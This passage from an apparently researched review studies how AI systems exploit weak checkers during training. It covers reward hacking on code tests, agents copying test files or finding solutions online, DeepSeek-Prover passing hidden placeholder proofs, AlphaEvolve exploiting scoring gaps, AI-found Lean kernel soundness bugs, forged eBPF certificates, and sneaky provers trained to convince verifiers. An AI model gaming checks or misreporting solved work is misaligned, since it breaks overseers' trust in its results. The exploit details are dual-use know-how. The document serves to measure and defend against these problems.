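| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3B | 0.81 | 45.6 points | 45% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.70 | 34.4 points | 63% |

For Qwen, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false acceptances on problems that the audit had marked as leaky, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Here a typical-case statistic predicted where false acceptances would be common. But 16 samples are too few to catch every flaw, and the training runs exposed leaks on 74 problems that had looked clean in the audit.

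The last column comes from a review of every false acceptance. The review found that in many cases the extra tests had rejected correct code or used invalid inputs, so the stricter checker was also flawed. Treating every disagreement as a bug would have roughly doubled the count of wrong programs.

The optimization was mild by current standards. Training improved held-out scores by only about 2 points on average, so the upper limit of 0.75 would be more than a third of the gain. The result provides little evidence about larger models, longer programs or longer runs, and Zhang makes no claim about them.

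### Selecting old errors or learning new ones

Weak tests can affect training in two ways. They may reward wrong programs that the model was already writing, which Zhang calls selection. The model may also learn from those rewards to write flawed programs that it rarely or never wrote before. This is learned exploitation, and it should show up as a rise in false acceptances.

To separate the two, Zhang looked at 11 recurring types of wrong output that passed the original tests. New samples from the untrained models already contained them. For 9 of the 11 types, the typical wrong output made up at least as large a share of false acceptances before training as after. Training also did not converge on one exploit, since all 55 programs confirmed as wrong in the largest group were different. Zhang did not preregister this part of the analysis and describes it as exploratory.

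The weak tests did create some pressure toward wrong answers. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false acceptance, so all the group's positive updates reinforced wrong programs. In other groups, false acceptances received the same advantage as the correct programs that passed.

There was likely no growth because the errors had little in common. A program that mishandles negative numbers may pass one problem's three tests, but the same mistake doesn't help on a problem about sorting words. By contrast, a list of train directions passes every puzzle, and a judge can wrongly accept "{" as the answer to any question. These tricks resemble the trigger words in the planted-error experiments, where one habit also worked everywhere. An auditor who finds a false acceptance can check whether the same flaw would pass on other tasks. If it would,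 the error rate before training is a poor forecast of the rate after training.

The rubric experiment falls in between. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 36% the answer met only part of a criterion, in 35% the judge credited something the answer did not state, and in 29% the judge accepted a related but different point. These shares barely changed during training or between judges, although the number of wrong credits rose. The model seems to have learned to make more of the errors it was already making.

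Audits of finished benchmark runs need a similar distinction, and *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) separates deliberate exploitation from passes that a weak checker let through. In one case of deliberate exploitation, an agent searched for the original version of the test file it was supposed to write and copied details from it. In one case of a weak checker, an agent put its tests in the wrong file and passed anyway, with no sign that it was trying to fool the checker. The score is equally wrong in both cases, but only deliberate exploitation suggests that the agent might do the same elsewhere.

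*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, includes an audit of this kind. A GPT-5.6 judge reviewed 500 passing runs on a set of 89 agent tasks and flagged 24, or 4.8%, as reward hacking. Counting these as failures lowers the pass rate from 70.2% to 66.9%. In one flagged run, the agent had to recover data from an encrypted log, accidentally deleted the log, and found the task's solution on GitHub. All 24 flagged runs came from 10 tasks. The pass rate implies eight runs per task, or 80 runs on those ten tasks, so at least 30% of the passes on them were flagged. The overall rate of 4.8% would greatly understate the problem for anyone who planned to train on tasks like those ten.

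### Errors from better generators are harder to detect

HumanEval's tests let through a larger share of GPT-4o's wrong programs than of Vicuna's, and language-model judges show a similar pattern. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers without a reference answer. When Qwen2.5-72B judged math solutions, it accepted 32% of the wrong ones from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of the wrong ones from Qwen3-32B.

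The researchers compared the models only on problems where every model had made at least one mistake, so the stronger model's errors didn't come from a different set of problems. They attribute the change to the kind of error each model makes. Weaker models often contradict themselves or make visible slips, whereas a stronger model may miss a case early and then reason consistently from there, so its solution reads like a correct one. In a separate review, a language model found fewer surface errors in the work of stronger models. The same overall pattern held for nearly all judges and in two other subject areas.

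Zhang found something similar for code, measuring AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct program higher than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance). DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.89 on programs by the small Qwen model that had wrongly passed MBPP's tests, but only 0.62 on its own wrongly accepted programs. Leniency toward its own work apparently doesn't explain the lower score, because when DeepSeek-V4-Pro and another advanced model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, each judged both models' programs, all four scores fell between 0.59 and 0.64. The programs came from different models and may also have differed in difficulty, so the comparison is only suggestive.

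Neither study trained the generator against the judge, but training constantly changes the generator, so a judge's error rate would probably drift. *Checking the Checkers* treats this drift as a hypothesis for checkers that have a reference answer, because the main evidence comes from judges without one.

### When a falling audit score is misleading

One response is to repeat the audit during training, using the current model's outputs. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that a common way of doing this can make a good checker look bad.

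Their argument applies when success has two parts and the checker covers only one. Suppose a math answer succeeds if it is correct and also appears in a box, as the instructions require, and a checker scores only the box. The audit measures how well this checker separates successes from all failures. If $q$ is the share of failures that have a box, the checker's AUC in the audit is

$$(1-q)A_{\text{own}}+q\,A_{\text{cross}}.$$

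Here $A_{\text{own}}$ measures how well it separates successes from unboxed answers, and $A_{\text{cross}}$ measures how well it separates successes from wrong boxed answers. A box checker can't make the second distinction, so its $A_{\text{cross}}$ is about 0.5.

On GSM8K, training raised the share of boxed answers from 42% to 98%. Nearly all the remaining failures were boxed but wrong, and $q$ rose from 0.16 to 0.96. The audit score fell from 0.92 to 0.51, barely better than guessing. The checker still distinguished boxed from unboxed answers almost perfectly ($A_{\text{own}}$ was 0.997 before training and 0.995 after), but the model now rarely left an answer unboxed. A flawless box checker would have had almost the same audit scores.

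Acting on such a score can mean choosing the worse checker. In a test with short comments labeled for emotion, one classifier detected annoyance and another mixed in information about gratitude. A comment counted as a success only if it showed neither emotion. The specialized classifier was better at detecting annoyance, with an AUC of 0.68 against 0.57, but the audit scored the mixed one higher, at 0.68 against 0.44. Retraining a checker on the current model's outputs causes a related problem, because those outputs may contain hardly any examples of the failure it must recognize. In an experiment with heart recordings (ECGs), retraining on overall success made the checker worse in every paired comparison and led to more violations of the requirement it was meant to enforce. Keeping examples of the old failures in the training data prevented this.

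The remedy is to test each checker on the kind of failure it is meant to catch, using deliberately collected examples if the current model no longer produces them. Estimating what the checker will let through today still requires a fresh sample from the current model, but that sample is a poor way to tell whether the checker itself has become worse.

### Different models facing the same checker

How often a flaw leads to false acceptances also depends on how likely each model is to exploit it. *Checking the Checkers* reports a benchmark in which 13 frontier models used tools to work on tasks and scripts graded the results. The share of exploits ranged from 0% to 22.3% across models.

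Part of this difference may come from ability, because a model has to find a flaw before it can use it. But earlier training also matters. The review describes an experiment in which models could overwrite the program that tested their answers. Researchers first trained six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained this trick, and then applied reinforcement learning. Two Qwen models began using the trick within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. The other four, including Llama-3.1-8B, used it little or not at all. Two of eight models that had not seen the examples learned the trick during reinforcement learning.

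In the benchmark with 13 models, closing the loopholes with stricter graders also cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, without reducing the share of tasks the models completed.

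## Cases from proof assistants and automated mathematics

In 2026, people and AI systems got the proof assistant Lean to accept proofs of false statements. Proof assistants should be among the hardest checkers to fool, because they accept a proof only after testing every step against fixed logical rules. Most of these people and systems were looking for bugs, so their results show that Lean had bugs but not that optimizing to pass the checker leads to exploiting them. Evidence for that has to come from systems that were only trying to prove a theorem.

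### What an accepted proof depends on

People and models write most Lean proofs as short commands called tactics, such as "simplify this" or "find a library lemma that fits". Lean's front end expands these into a proof term, which records every logical step, and passes the term to the kernel, a much smaller program that checks it. If a bug in the front end produces a bad term, the kernel should reject it. A bug in the kernel is more serious because it could let through a proof of False, a statement that has no valid proof and from which every other statement follows.

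Lean's kernel accepts axioms without proof. Ordinary Lean mathematics uses three standard ones, but an author can also write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean then fills the gap with a placeholder axiom that can prove anything. The kernel accepts the result because the proof is valid given that axiom. To notice the gap, a reader has to look for Lean's warning or have Lean list the axioms the theorem depends on.

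A malicious Lean file could also tamper with the check itself, because Lean files can run arbitrary programs while they compile. Lean's *Comparator* is a tool for checking proofs from people one doesn't trust. The person who wants the proof writes the statement in a trusted file, and the submitter sends a second file with the same statement and a proof. Comparator compiles the submission in a sandbox, exports it as plain data, and confirms that the statement and all its definitions match. It then checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms and runs the kernel on it. An optional setting also runs nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language.

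Comparator's guarantee assumes that the sandbox is secure, that at least one of the kernels used is correct, and that the trusted file states the right theorem. The guarantee is weaker when the submitter has to supply a definition. For example, a challenge may ask for a proposition equivalent to some conjecture, where the intended answer is "true" or "false". A submitter can instead supply the conjecture itself and prove in one line that it is equivalent to itself. The documentation therefore requires an additional check, possibly by a person, for every challenge of this type.

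### The search for kernel bugs

An April 2026 experiment found errors outside the code that had been proved correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how a Claude agent fuzzed lean-zip, a file-compression program with a Lean proof that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on. It also found that a 156-byte archive that falsely listed an enormous file size could crash lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had verified.

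A bug in Lean's kernel became known in July. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it let a malicious program obtain a proof of False. The program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where simpler attacks already worked, and Comparator was unaffected. The release notes don't state whether Hulin was looking for bugs, but a system writing ordinary proofs would have been unlikely to write such a program.

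Three days after that release, on 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Kumar's file contained no "sorry", and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

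In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean and leads its development, traces the false proof to Lean's handling of nested data types. An example of such a type is a tree whose branches are stored as a list of smaller trees. When the kernel processed a nested type, it dropped arguments that the type never used without checking them. Lean's front end does check them, but a program can bypass it and send the declaration directly to the kernel. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it, and the developers pushed a fix an hour later.

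Nanoda had no such gap, but its old version had an unrelated bug, which its author had fixed the week before. The part of the proof that Lean's kernel never checked was built so that the old nanoda would accept it. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda bug report. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes the combination as a demonstration by Kumar, and the close fit between the two bugs makes deliberate construction by far the most likely explanation. The postmortem does not record the model's instructions, so the case cannot be used as evidence of drift.

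Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve resulting or related kernel changes. Five fixed definite soundness bugs, and two of those five, including the Collatz bug, could get a false proof through Comparator if it ran only the official kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) adds three more routes to a proof of False. These are the main cases:

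| Fixed in | Fault | Found by | Result with nanoda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.2, July | Skipped an argument of a nested type | Kumar, with AI | Old version accepted the proof |
| 4.33.0, August | Failed to recognize some types as possible propositions | OpenAI | Rejected |
| 4.33.1, August | Let earlier comparisons change later ones | OpenAI | Rejected |
| 4.33.1, August | Misjudged whether some terms were propositions | OpenAI | Accepted |
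| 4.33.1, August | Corrupted memory when a counter overflowed | OpenAI | Unaffected |

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) attributes the last three to adversarial testing with AI. All three require deliberately constructed input, so they matter to someone checking untrusted proofs but not to a mathematician compiling their own.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a bug outside Lean's kernel. The security company was trying out GPT-5.6 for code review when it found that one of Lean's text functions behaved differently in compiled code than in its logical definition. Lean has an option to trust the results of compiled code, and using it with this function yields a contradiction, from which Fermat's Last Theorem follows immediately. The option adds an axiom to the theorem's list of axioms, so Comparator would reject the proof unless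 the person checking it had permitted that axiom.

Some Lean users suggested restricting the programs that a Lean file can run. De Moura rejects this because an attacker can also write compiled files directly or modify memory, so the kernel has to reject bad declarations on its own. This is the usual argument for a small trusted core. If the core rejects bad proofs however they are produced, the approver doesn't need to predict how that will happen.

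### A prover that exploited a gap while proving theorems

The clearest case of drift is DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained by reinforcement learning on whether Lean accepted its proofs. Its developers reported in 2025 that it sometimes exploited a bug in Lean 4.9.0. A tactic that searches the library for a useful lemma could leave a gap in the proof without reporting a "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The proof then compiled and passed a scan for the word "sorry", although it still depended on the placeholder's axiom.

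Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how often this happened under Lean 4.15.0, where the pattern still worked. They ran the model with two methods on 659 problems from PutnamBench, a collection based on a difficult university mathematics competition. One method made independent attempts at each problem, and the other used a tree search that proposed intermediate steps and spent more attempts on those whose proofs compiled or that a language-model critic rated highly. They then listed the axioms each accepted proof relied on.

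| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems "solved" | Dependent on the placeholder | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 4 | 31% |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 8 | 44% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 41% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 43% |

With independent attempts, quadrupling the budget added four bogus solutions and one genuine one. Wrong acceptances also became more common with more attempts on HumanEval. The tree search used the same faulty test, so it too rewarded bogus proofs, but their share was similar to that with independent attempts. The counts come from single runs and are too small to show that the search favored proofs that exploited the fault, and Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the bogus proofs to the search.

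The same audit found no such proof among the model's accepted solutions to MiniF2F, an easier set of competition problems, of which the model solved 75% to 83%. The model sometimes tried the pattern there, but it never worked. The pattern also never worked on two sets of physics problems, perhaps because the model didn't know the formal physics well enough to build the surrounding proof. An approver who had audited the model only on MiniF2F would have measured a false-acceptance rate of zero for this flaw, but 31% to 44% of the accepted PutnamBench solutions contained it.

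Nobody asked the model to look for bugs, so this is drift in the relevant sense. But it is unclear how much of the behavior came from reinforcement learning, because Vamshi and Yang tested a finished model. Two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a distilled version of Kimina-Prover, produced no accepted proofs that depended on the placeholder in any experiment. The kernel correctly checked a proof that rested on an extra axiom, but the software around it failed to look for that axiom. Listing the axioms of each proof before rewarding it would have removed every case in the table.

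Lean users have suggested a broader test that mixes statements known to be false into the training problems. If the checker accepted a proof of one, that would reveal a fault, even of a kind nobody had anticipated. This test would catch a kernel bug that allows any statement to be proved, but not a training problem whose formal statement is true, though easier than intended.

Numerical checkers leave more room for drift. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, repeatedly modifies programs that construct mathematical objects and keeps the versions that score best. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner reported in 2025 that it exploited gaps in the scoring programs, including ones that tested a condition at finitely many points instead of everywhere. To see how this works, suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the checker tests it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function

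$$f(x)=(x-0.505)^2-0.00002$$

passes at all 101 points but is negative at 0.505. If a lower function scores better, the search has a reason to dip below zero between the test points. An honest mathematician would rarely submit such a function by accident, so the checker's record on human submissions would not reveal the problem.

### How much a second kernel helps

De Moura concludes from the Collatz case that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs and an outdated copy of nanoda. The Lean Language Reference warns that one proof can exploit unrelated bugs in two checkers at once. Both points are correct, and the protection a second kernel gives depends on how the submitter searches.

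Suppose a model's drafts trigger a bug in one kernel once in 10,000 attempts, and an unrelated bug in another kernel equally often. A training run with 160,000 drafts would then get an invalid proof past the first kernel about 16 times. If a proof must pass both kernels to earn a reward, an invalid one has to trigger both bugs. If the bugs are triggered independently, that happens once in 100 million drafts, so the run would most likely never produce such a proof. Someone searching for bugs can find each one separately and then combine them, as long as they fit together in one proof. The second kernel then roughly doubles the work instead of multiplying it by 10,000. A training setup that gives partial reward for passing each kernel would let the model do the same.

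This protection is lost when both kernels make the same mistake. Nanoda is an independent implementation, yet it accepted OpenAI's proof based on misjudged propositions. Lean4lean, another kernel, had the Collatz bug because its author had carried over the official kernel's treatment of data types. A false proof therefore faces fewer independent checks than the number of kernels suggests.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that second checkers are worth the effort. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) compares storing full proofs for another checker to towing a spare car that turns out to be broken too. Paulson knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had passed, and proposes a smaller kernel instead. Isabelle and the related HOL systems build data types and recursive functions out of a few basic rules, so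 mistakes in those constructions cannot create a contradiction. Lean and Rocq, another widely used proof assistant, build more of these constructions into the kernel, and Paulson attributes several soundness bugs in Rocq to that choice.

Two days later, de Moura's postmortem supplied counterexamples to the historical claim, because nanoda caught all the other programming mistakes that OpenAI's system had found in Lean's kernel. However, these were test cases that nobody had tried to pass off as real theorems. Paulson's argument for small kernels is unaffected, since the Collatz bug was in the kind of machinery that Isabelle keeps outside its kernel.

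Lean's developers have since kept the large kernel but added checks on it. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) announced four additional kernels and a command that runs a proof through all of them. One, con-leche, comes with a proof that anything it accepts has a model in set theory. It therefore cannot accept a proof of False if the set theory is consistent and the compiled program behaves as written. Claude wrote the kernel and its proof under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. Another, con-ron, is a translation of con-leche into Rust, so a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime is unlikely to affect both.

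The official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, so the argument is slightly circular. A bug in the official kernel could in principle have let a false proof of consistency pass, but there is no sign that this happened. De Moura expects the verification of lean4lean to be finished within months, which would add a third verified kernel.

Extra kernels and bug fixes only help people who use them. Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"* runs the Collatz bug's test case through 19 programs. Fifteen reject it, including current versions of the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean. Version 4.28.0 of the official kernel, an older release, still accepts it.

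### Valid proofs of the wrong theorem

Checking a proof with more kernels cannot reveal that the proved statement differs from the intended one. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The formal version required the sum of the primes minus the even number to be 0, instead of requiring the two to be equal. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0, and the primes 3 and 3 pass as a solution for 20 and every other even number from 6 upward. All six kernels accepted the proof, but a direct calculation found that the pair was wrong for 999,997 of the 999,998 numbers tested.

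Karazoupis made that error on purpose, but *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, describes one that is easy to make by accident. Someone writes Fermat's Last Theorem as "for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$, if $n\ge 3$ then $a^n+b^n\ne c^n$". Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$, so this statement is false. Lean compiles the statement without an error but rejects any attempted proof of it.

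Selection treats these two kinds of misstatement differently. A prover cannot earn a reward from a statement that is accidentally false, while one that is accidentally trivial is easy money. Suppose 5% of the statements in a training set are trivial by mistake and the model proves all of those, but only 1% of the faithful ones. Then

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95\times0.01}=84\%$$

of the accepted proofs are worthless, even though an audit of the training set would find that 95% of its statements are faithful. A better prover lowers this share, because it solves more of the faithful problems. On a collection of open conjectures, where honest success is rare, the share stays high.

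A Lean expert can usually read the statement of a famous theorem and see what it means, but some statements depend on a great deal of new code. Xena reports that a proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases, and considers the existence of a proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. A proof is good evidence that the definitions don't leave out a group, since the theorem would then be false, but weaker evidence that they exclude every group that doesn't belong.

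A proof can also establish a smaller result than readers assume. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard counted 290 results with Lean code. In about 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, the paper on Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, has Lean code for one of its corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, so this isn't a case of a model exploiting a checker, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside the headline result could still be misled.

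When an AI system translates a written proof into Lean, acceptance by Lean is even weaker evidence about the original. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that a translator that aims only to produce code that compiles may change the argument until the code compiles. They find that OpenAI's Lean proof of blowup in the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof still establishes its formal theorem, but it doesn't show that the steps in the paper are correct. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is in general harder than any problem a computer can solve. Like other worst-case results, this doesn't estimate how often translations of real papers go wrong.

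### Sound proofs and an open bet

The failures are few compared with the amount of mathematics Lean has checked. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines, written by more than 700 contributors. Con-leche can check the whole library in about 100 seconds. If none of Mathlib's theorems depends on a kernel error, and they were a random sample of similar work, the 95% upper limit for the rate of such errors would be about one in 100,000 theorems.

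That is strong evidence about proofs like Mathlib's, which people wrote to be understood and other people reviewed. It gives no useful bound for Kumar's proof or OpenAI's test cases, because the searches that produced them began with a known or suspected fault. It also doesn't cover misstated theorems, which every kernel would accept. AI-written proofs that nobody designed to exploit a bug fall in between, and the DeepSeek counts show that their false acceptance rate can depend heavily on the problems and on what the surrounding software checks.

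AI has also made proofs much longer. Thomas Hales led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days and 13 million lines. Buzzard's machine ran out of memory compiling it, so Anthropic gave him access to one with 96 cores and 500 GB. De Moura mentions another project of more than 50 million lines and acknowledges that the current method for running external kernels does not scale that far. The longest proofs are the hardest for people to read and, for now, to recheck with a second kernel. An approver who trusts the announcement because rechecking is impractical is using a fail-open rule, which lets a proof pass when the check isn't run.

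A short proof can also overload the kernel by making it compute an enormous number. Lean 4.33.1 introduced a default limit of 128 MB per number, and the kernel now rejects anything larger. The limit also blocks a few legitimate calculations, but their authors can raise it.

In September 2026, two people who work on formal verification bet $256 on whether a flawed proof would fool Lean's experts by September 2027. An AI system must write the proof, Comparator must accept it, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must discuss it publicly. The flaw must then take at least 48 hours to find, and it can be either a subtle misstatement or a bug in Lean. The Collatz disproof would have been a poor candidate, because people who examined it could see that it was a cheat.

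The bettor who expects such a proof argues that AI companies will train models heavily on whether Lean accepts their proofs, and that this kind of training regularly produces cheating. This bettor also thinks it is unclear whether OpenAI found all of its Lean bugs deliberately or came across some during training, although Lean's release notes describe adversarial testing. The other bettor, who writes software for inspecting and extending Lean, also expects models to cheat but thinks experts will catch them quickly, because exploits tend to need unusual code and experts can inspect an exported proof in many ways without running the submitter's programs. That argument is weakest for misstated theorems, where the proof contains nothing unusual, and the second bettor concedes having analyzed them only lightly.

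## Making the submitter prove its output acceptable

An approver can reject everything the checker fails to confirm, leaving the submitter to find a version the checker can confirm. Lean's Comparator works this way, because the submitter has to supply the proof. The submitter then gains nothing when the checker times out or returns an unknown result, so an optimizer has a reason to produce artifacts that are easy to check. If this works, optimization moves submissions away from inputs that are hard for the checker, which is the opposite of what the claim about optimized artifacts implies.

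The rule does nothing to prevent false acceptances. In the earlier worked example, the approver refused every timeout, yet 91% of the programs it accepted on the hard task were flawed. Under the rule, the approver also refuses some correct work, although the planted-error experiments suggest that wrongful refusals harm training less than wrongful acceptances that a model can learn to trigger.

### Wentworth and Christiano on checking and producing

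Checking work is not always easier than producing it, as the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in his 2022 essay "Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General". His counterexample was programs that halt. Anyone can write one, but no algorithm can tell for every program whether it halts. People often cite the widespread belief that P ≠ NP to argue that checking must be easier, but NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so their argument covers only cases where checking is easy.

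How hard it is to tell whether a program halts depends on who picks the program. Someone who has to write a halting program can choose one they understand, such as a program that prints one word and stops, but a general checker has to handle any program it is given.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that the approver can be choosy too. If a customer orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall, the supplier can make one of twelve inches. The customer would need very precise instruments to measure a pile of 6.000001 inches, but can ask for a taller one instead. In the same way, an approver who can't tell whether a program halts can send it back.

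Wentworth thought this less promising against an adversary, who looks for artifacts that fool both the checker and the person relying on it. For example, writing secure software is easier than verifying that someone else's software is secure. Christiano attributed such cases almost entirely to the attacker being able to concentrate on hiding one flaw while the defender has to cover everything. But once somebody has found the flaw, its existence is usually easy to confirm, so the approver can have other AI systems search for flaws and check only what they report.

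Christiano asked for an example of a vulnerability that is hard to confirm even after someone points it out. Wentworth answered that people would seldom notice such examples, so not having seen any proves little. Christiano replied that software could settle the question, because anyone who claims to have found a vulnerability can demonstrate it by attacking the program. Christiano had also reviewed results from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking C code, and found the tricks easy to recognize once someone pointed them out. Another reader objected that even if a helper reports flaws, its reports give no reason to believe that none are left.

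Christiano added that delegating work requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. That may be enough for people who fear punishment, but a training run responds to average reward. If passing earns 1 and the approver catches a trick 30% of the time, the trick earns 0.7 on average, more than the 0.6 for honest work that passes 60% of the time. Subtracting 1 whenever the approver catches the trick lowers its average to 0.4, which makes honest work the better strategy.

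Sending unclear work back doesn't help when the approver can't state what they want. Wentworth imagined an AI system that gives someone a proof that a certain refrigerator is best by their own long-term values. The buyer can't tell whether the proof's assumptions about those values are right, so even a perfectly clear proof can lead them to the wrong refrigerator.

### Linux refuses what it cannot analyze

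The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, applies a fail-closed rule to eBPF programs, which are small programs that users run inside it, for example to filter network traffic. A faulty one could crash the whole machine, so the eBPF verifier first examines the compiled instructions along every path and refuses any program it can't prove safe.

Some programs take too long to examine. According to eBPF Docs, the verifier inspects at most one million instructions, counted over all paths. A sequence of 20 independent yes-or-no branches has $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 paths, so a short program can exceed the limit, although the verifier skips situations it has already covered.

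The verifier rejects other programs because its analysis is too coarse. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026) give an example in *Keel*. A program writes two records one after the other into an 800-byte buffer. If the first takes $u$ bytes, the program allows the second at most $800-u$, so the two always fit. But the verifier tracks the range of each number separately. Those ranges allow the second record to start anywhere between 0 and 800 and to be up to 800 bytes long, which could put its end at byte 1,600, so the verifier rejects the program.

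Programmers adapt their code to satisfy the verifier. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) examines 72 code changes in three eBPF projects, all made after the verifier had rejected a safe program. The most common change, in 27 cases, was to split or simplify a program that exceeded a limit. In 22 cases, programmers rewrote the source code so that the compiler would produce instructions the verifier could follow. BMC, an eBPF cache that speeds up the data store Memcached, should need only two programs, but the limits at the time forced its developers to split it into seven and restrict the size of the data it handled.

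This is the adaptation Christiano's reply predicts, but it is laborious. One reason, according to *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026), is that the error message identifies the instruction where the verifier stopped, while the program lost the necessary proof at an earlier one. The 72 changes also don't show how many correct programs people abandoned because of the rule, since a programmer who gives up leaves no change to count.

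Submitters can get many of these programs accepted by supplying proofs. Sun (2025) proposed this for Linux in *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*. When the verifier cannot show that a program is safe, it writes a formula stating that the program reaches this point and violates the safety condition. An SMT solver outside the kernel tries to refute the formula, and the kernel only checks the refutation. For the program with two records, the proof takes 33 steps and rests on the identity $u+(800-u)=800$. The kernel therefore has to trust only a proof checker of about 5,000 lines, rather than a solver of more than 500,000. With proofs, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had previously refused. Sun selected the 512 from 1,588 compiled files, some of which came from the same source code.

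The small proof checker had serious bugs. Sun's tests on benchmark programs and proofs had found no memory errors, but Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs when they tried to prove the checker correct, including a write past the end of an array. One rule was valid only if multiplication never overflowed. With 8-bit numbers, 64 × 2 wraps around to −128, so the rule can produce a false equation, and a proof can derive any conclusion from it. Cai and colleagues built a 13-step certificate that the checker accepted as a refutation of every formula, including true ones. A submitter could use it to get an unsafe program past a safety check.

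Cai and colleagues then wrote a replacement, Keel, with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid refutations. They ran the 1,588 files on two kernels, one with each checker. Both kernels loaded the same 1,226 files and refused the same 362. Keel rejected the forged certificates that the old checker had accepted. The verdicts on ordinary programs had not revealed that the old checker would accept a proof of any claim, even a false one.

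Keel's guarantee still depends on the eBPF verifier generating the right formula, and that formula covers only what the verifier's rules cover. *Heimdall* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) describes nine kinds of bugs in programs that the verifier accepts. One program, which records the commands people type, fills in only part of an 84-byte message but sends all of it. The remaining bytes contained leftover kernel memory, including addresses useful to an attacker. The verifier permits this for privileged users by design. Two other programs returned the code 2, which means "drop this packet" at the point in the kernel where they were attached but "pass it" at another attachment point.

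Dasu and colleagues found nine such bugs in 115 real programs, and developers have fixed eight. Nobody had optimized these programs to pass the verifier. Rewarding a model only for getting programs accepted would give even less incentive to fill in the whole message, because the extra instructions would not increase the reward.

Other flaws lie in the code around the verifier. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,766 eBPF vulnerabilities, collected mostly from kernel fixes. About 19% were in the verifier and 67% in the runtime, the part of the kernel that programs interact with after approval. Perfecting the verifier would not fix the runtime flaws.

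The evidence from Linux also comes mainly from programmers who want their programs to work. Jia and colleagues describe eBPF's safety rules as protection against programming errors rather than malicious attacks, and report that in practice its developers no longer pursue use by unprivileged users. eBPF's record is good evidence that honest submitters adapt to a strict checker, but weaker evidence about a search that would exploit any flaw it found.

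### Training a model to write checkable answers

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) similarly trained a large language model, the prover, to write solutions to school math problems that would convince a much smaller model, the verifier. The verifier scored how convincing each solution was. The prompt told the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. Helpful provers earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and sneaky provers earned it for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. Before each new round, the researchers trained a fresh verifier on solutions from the earlier provers.

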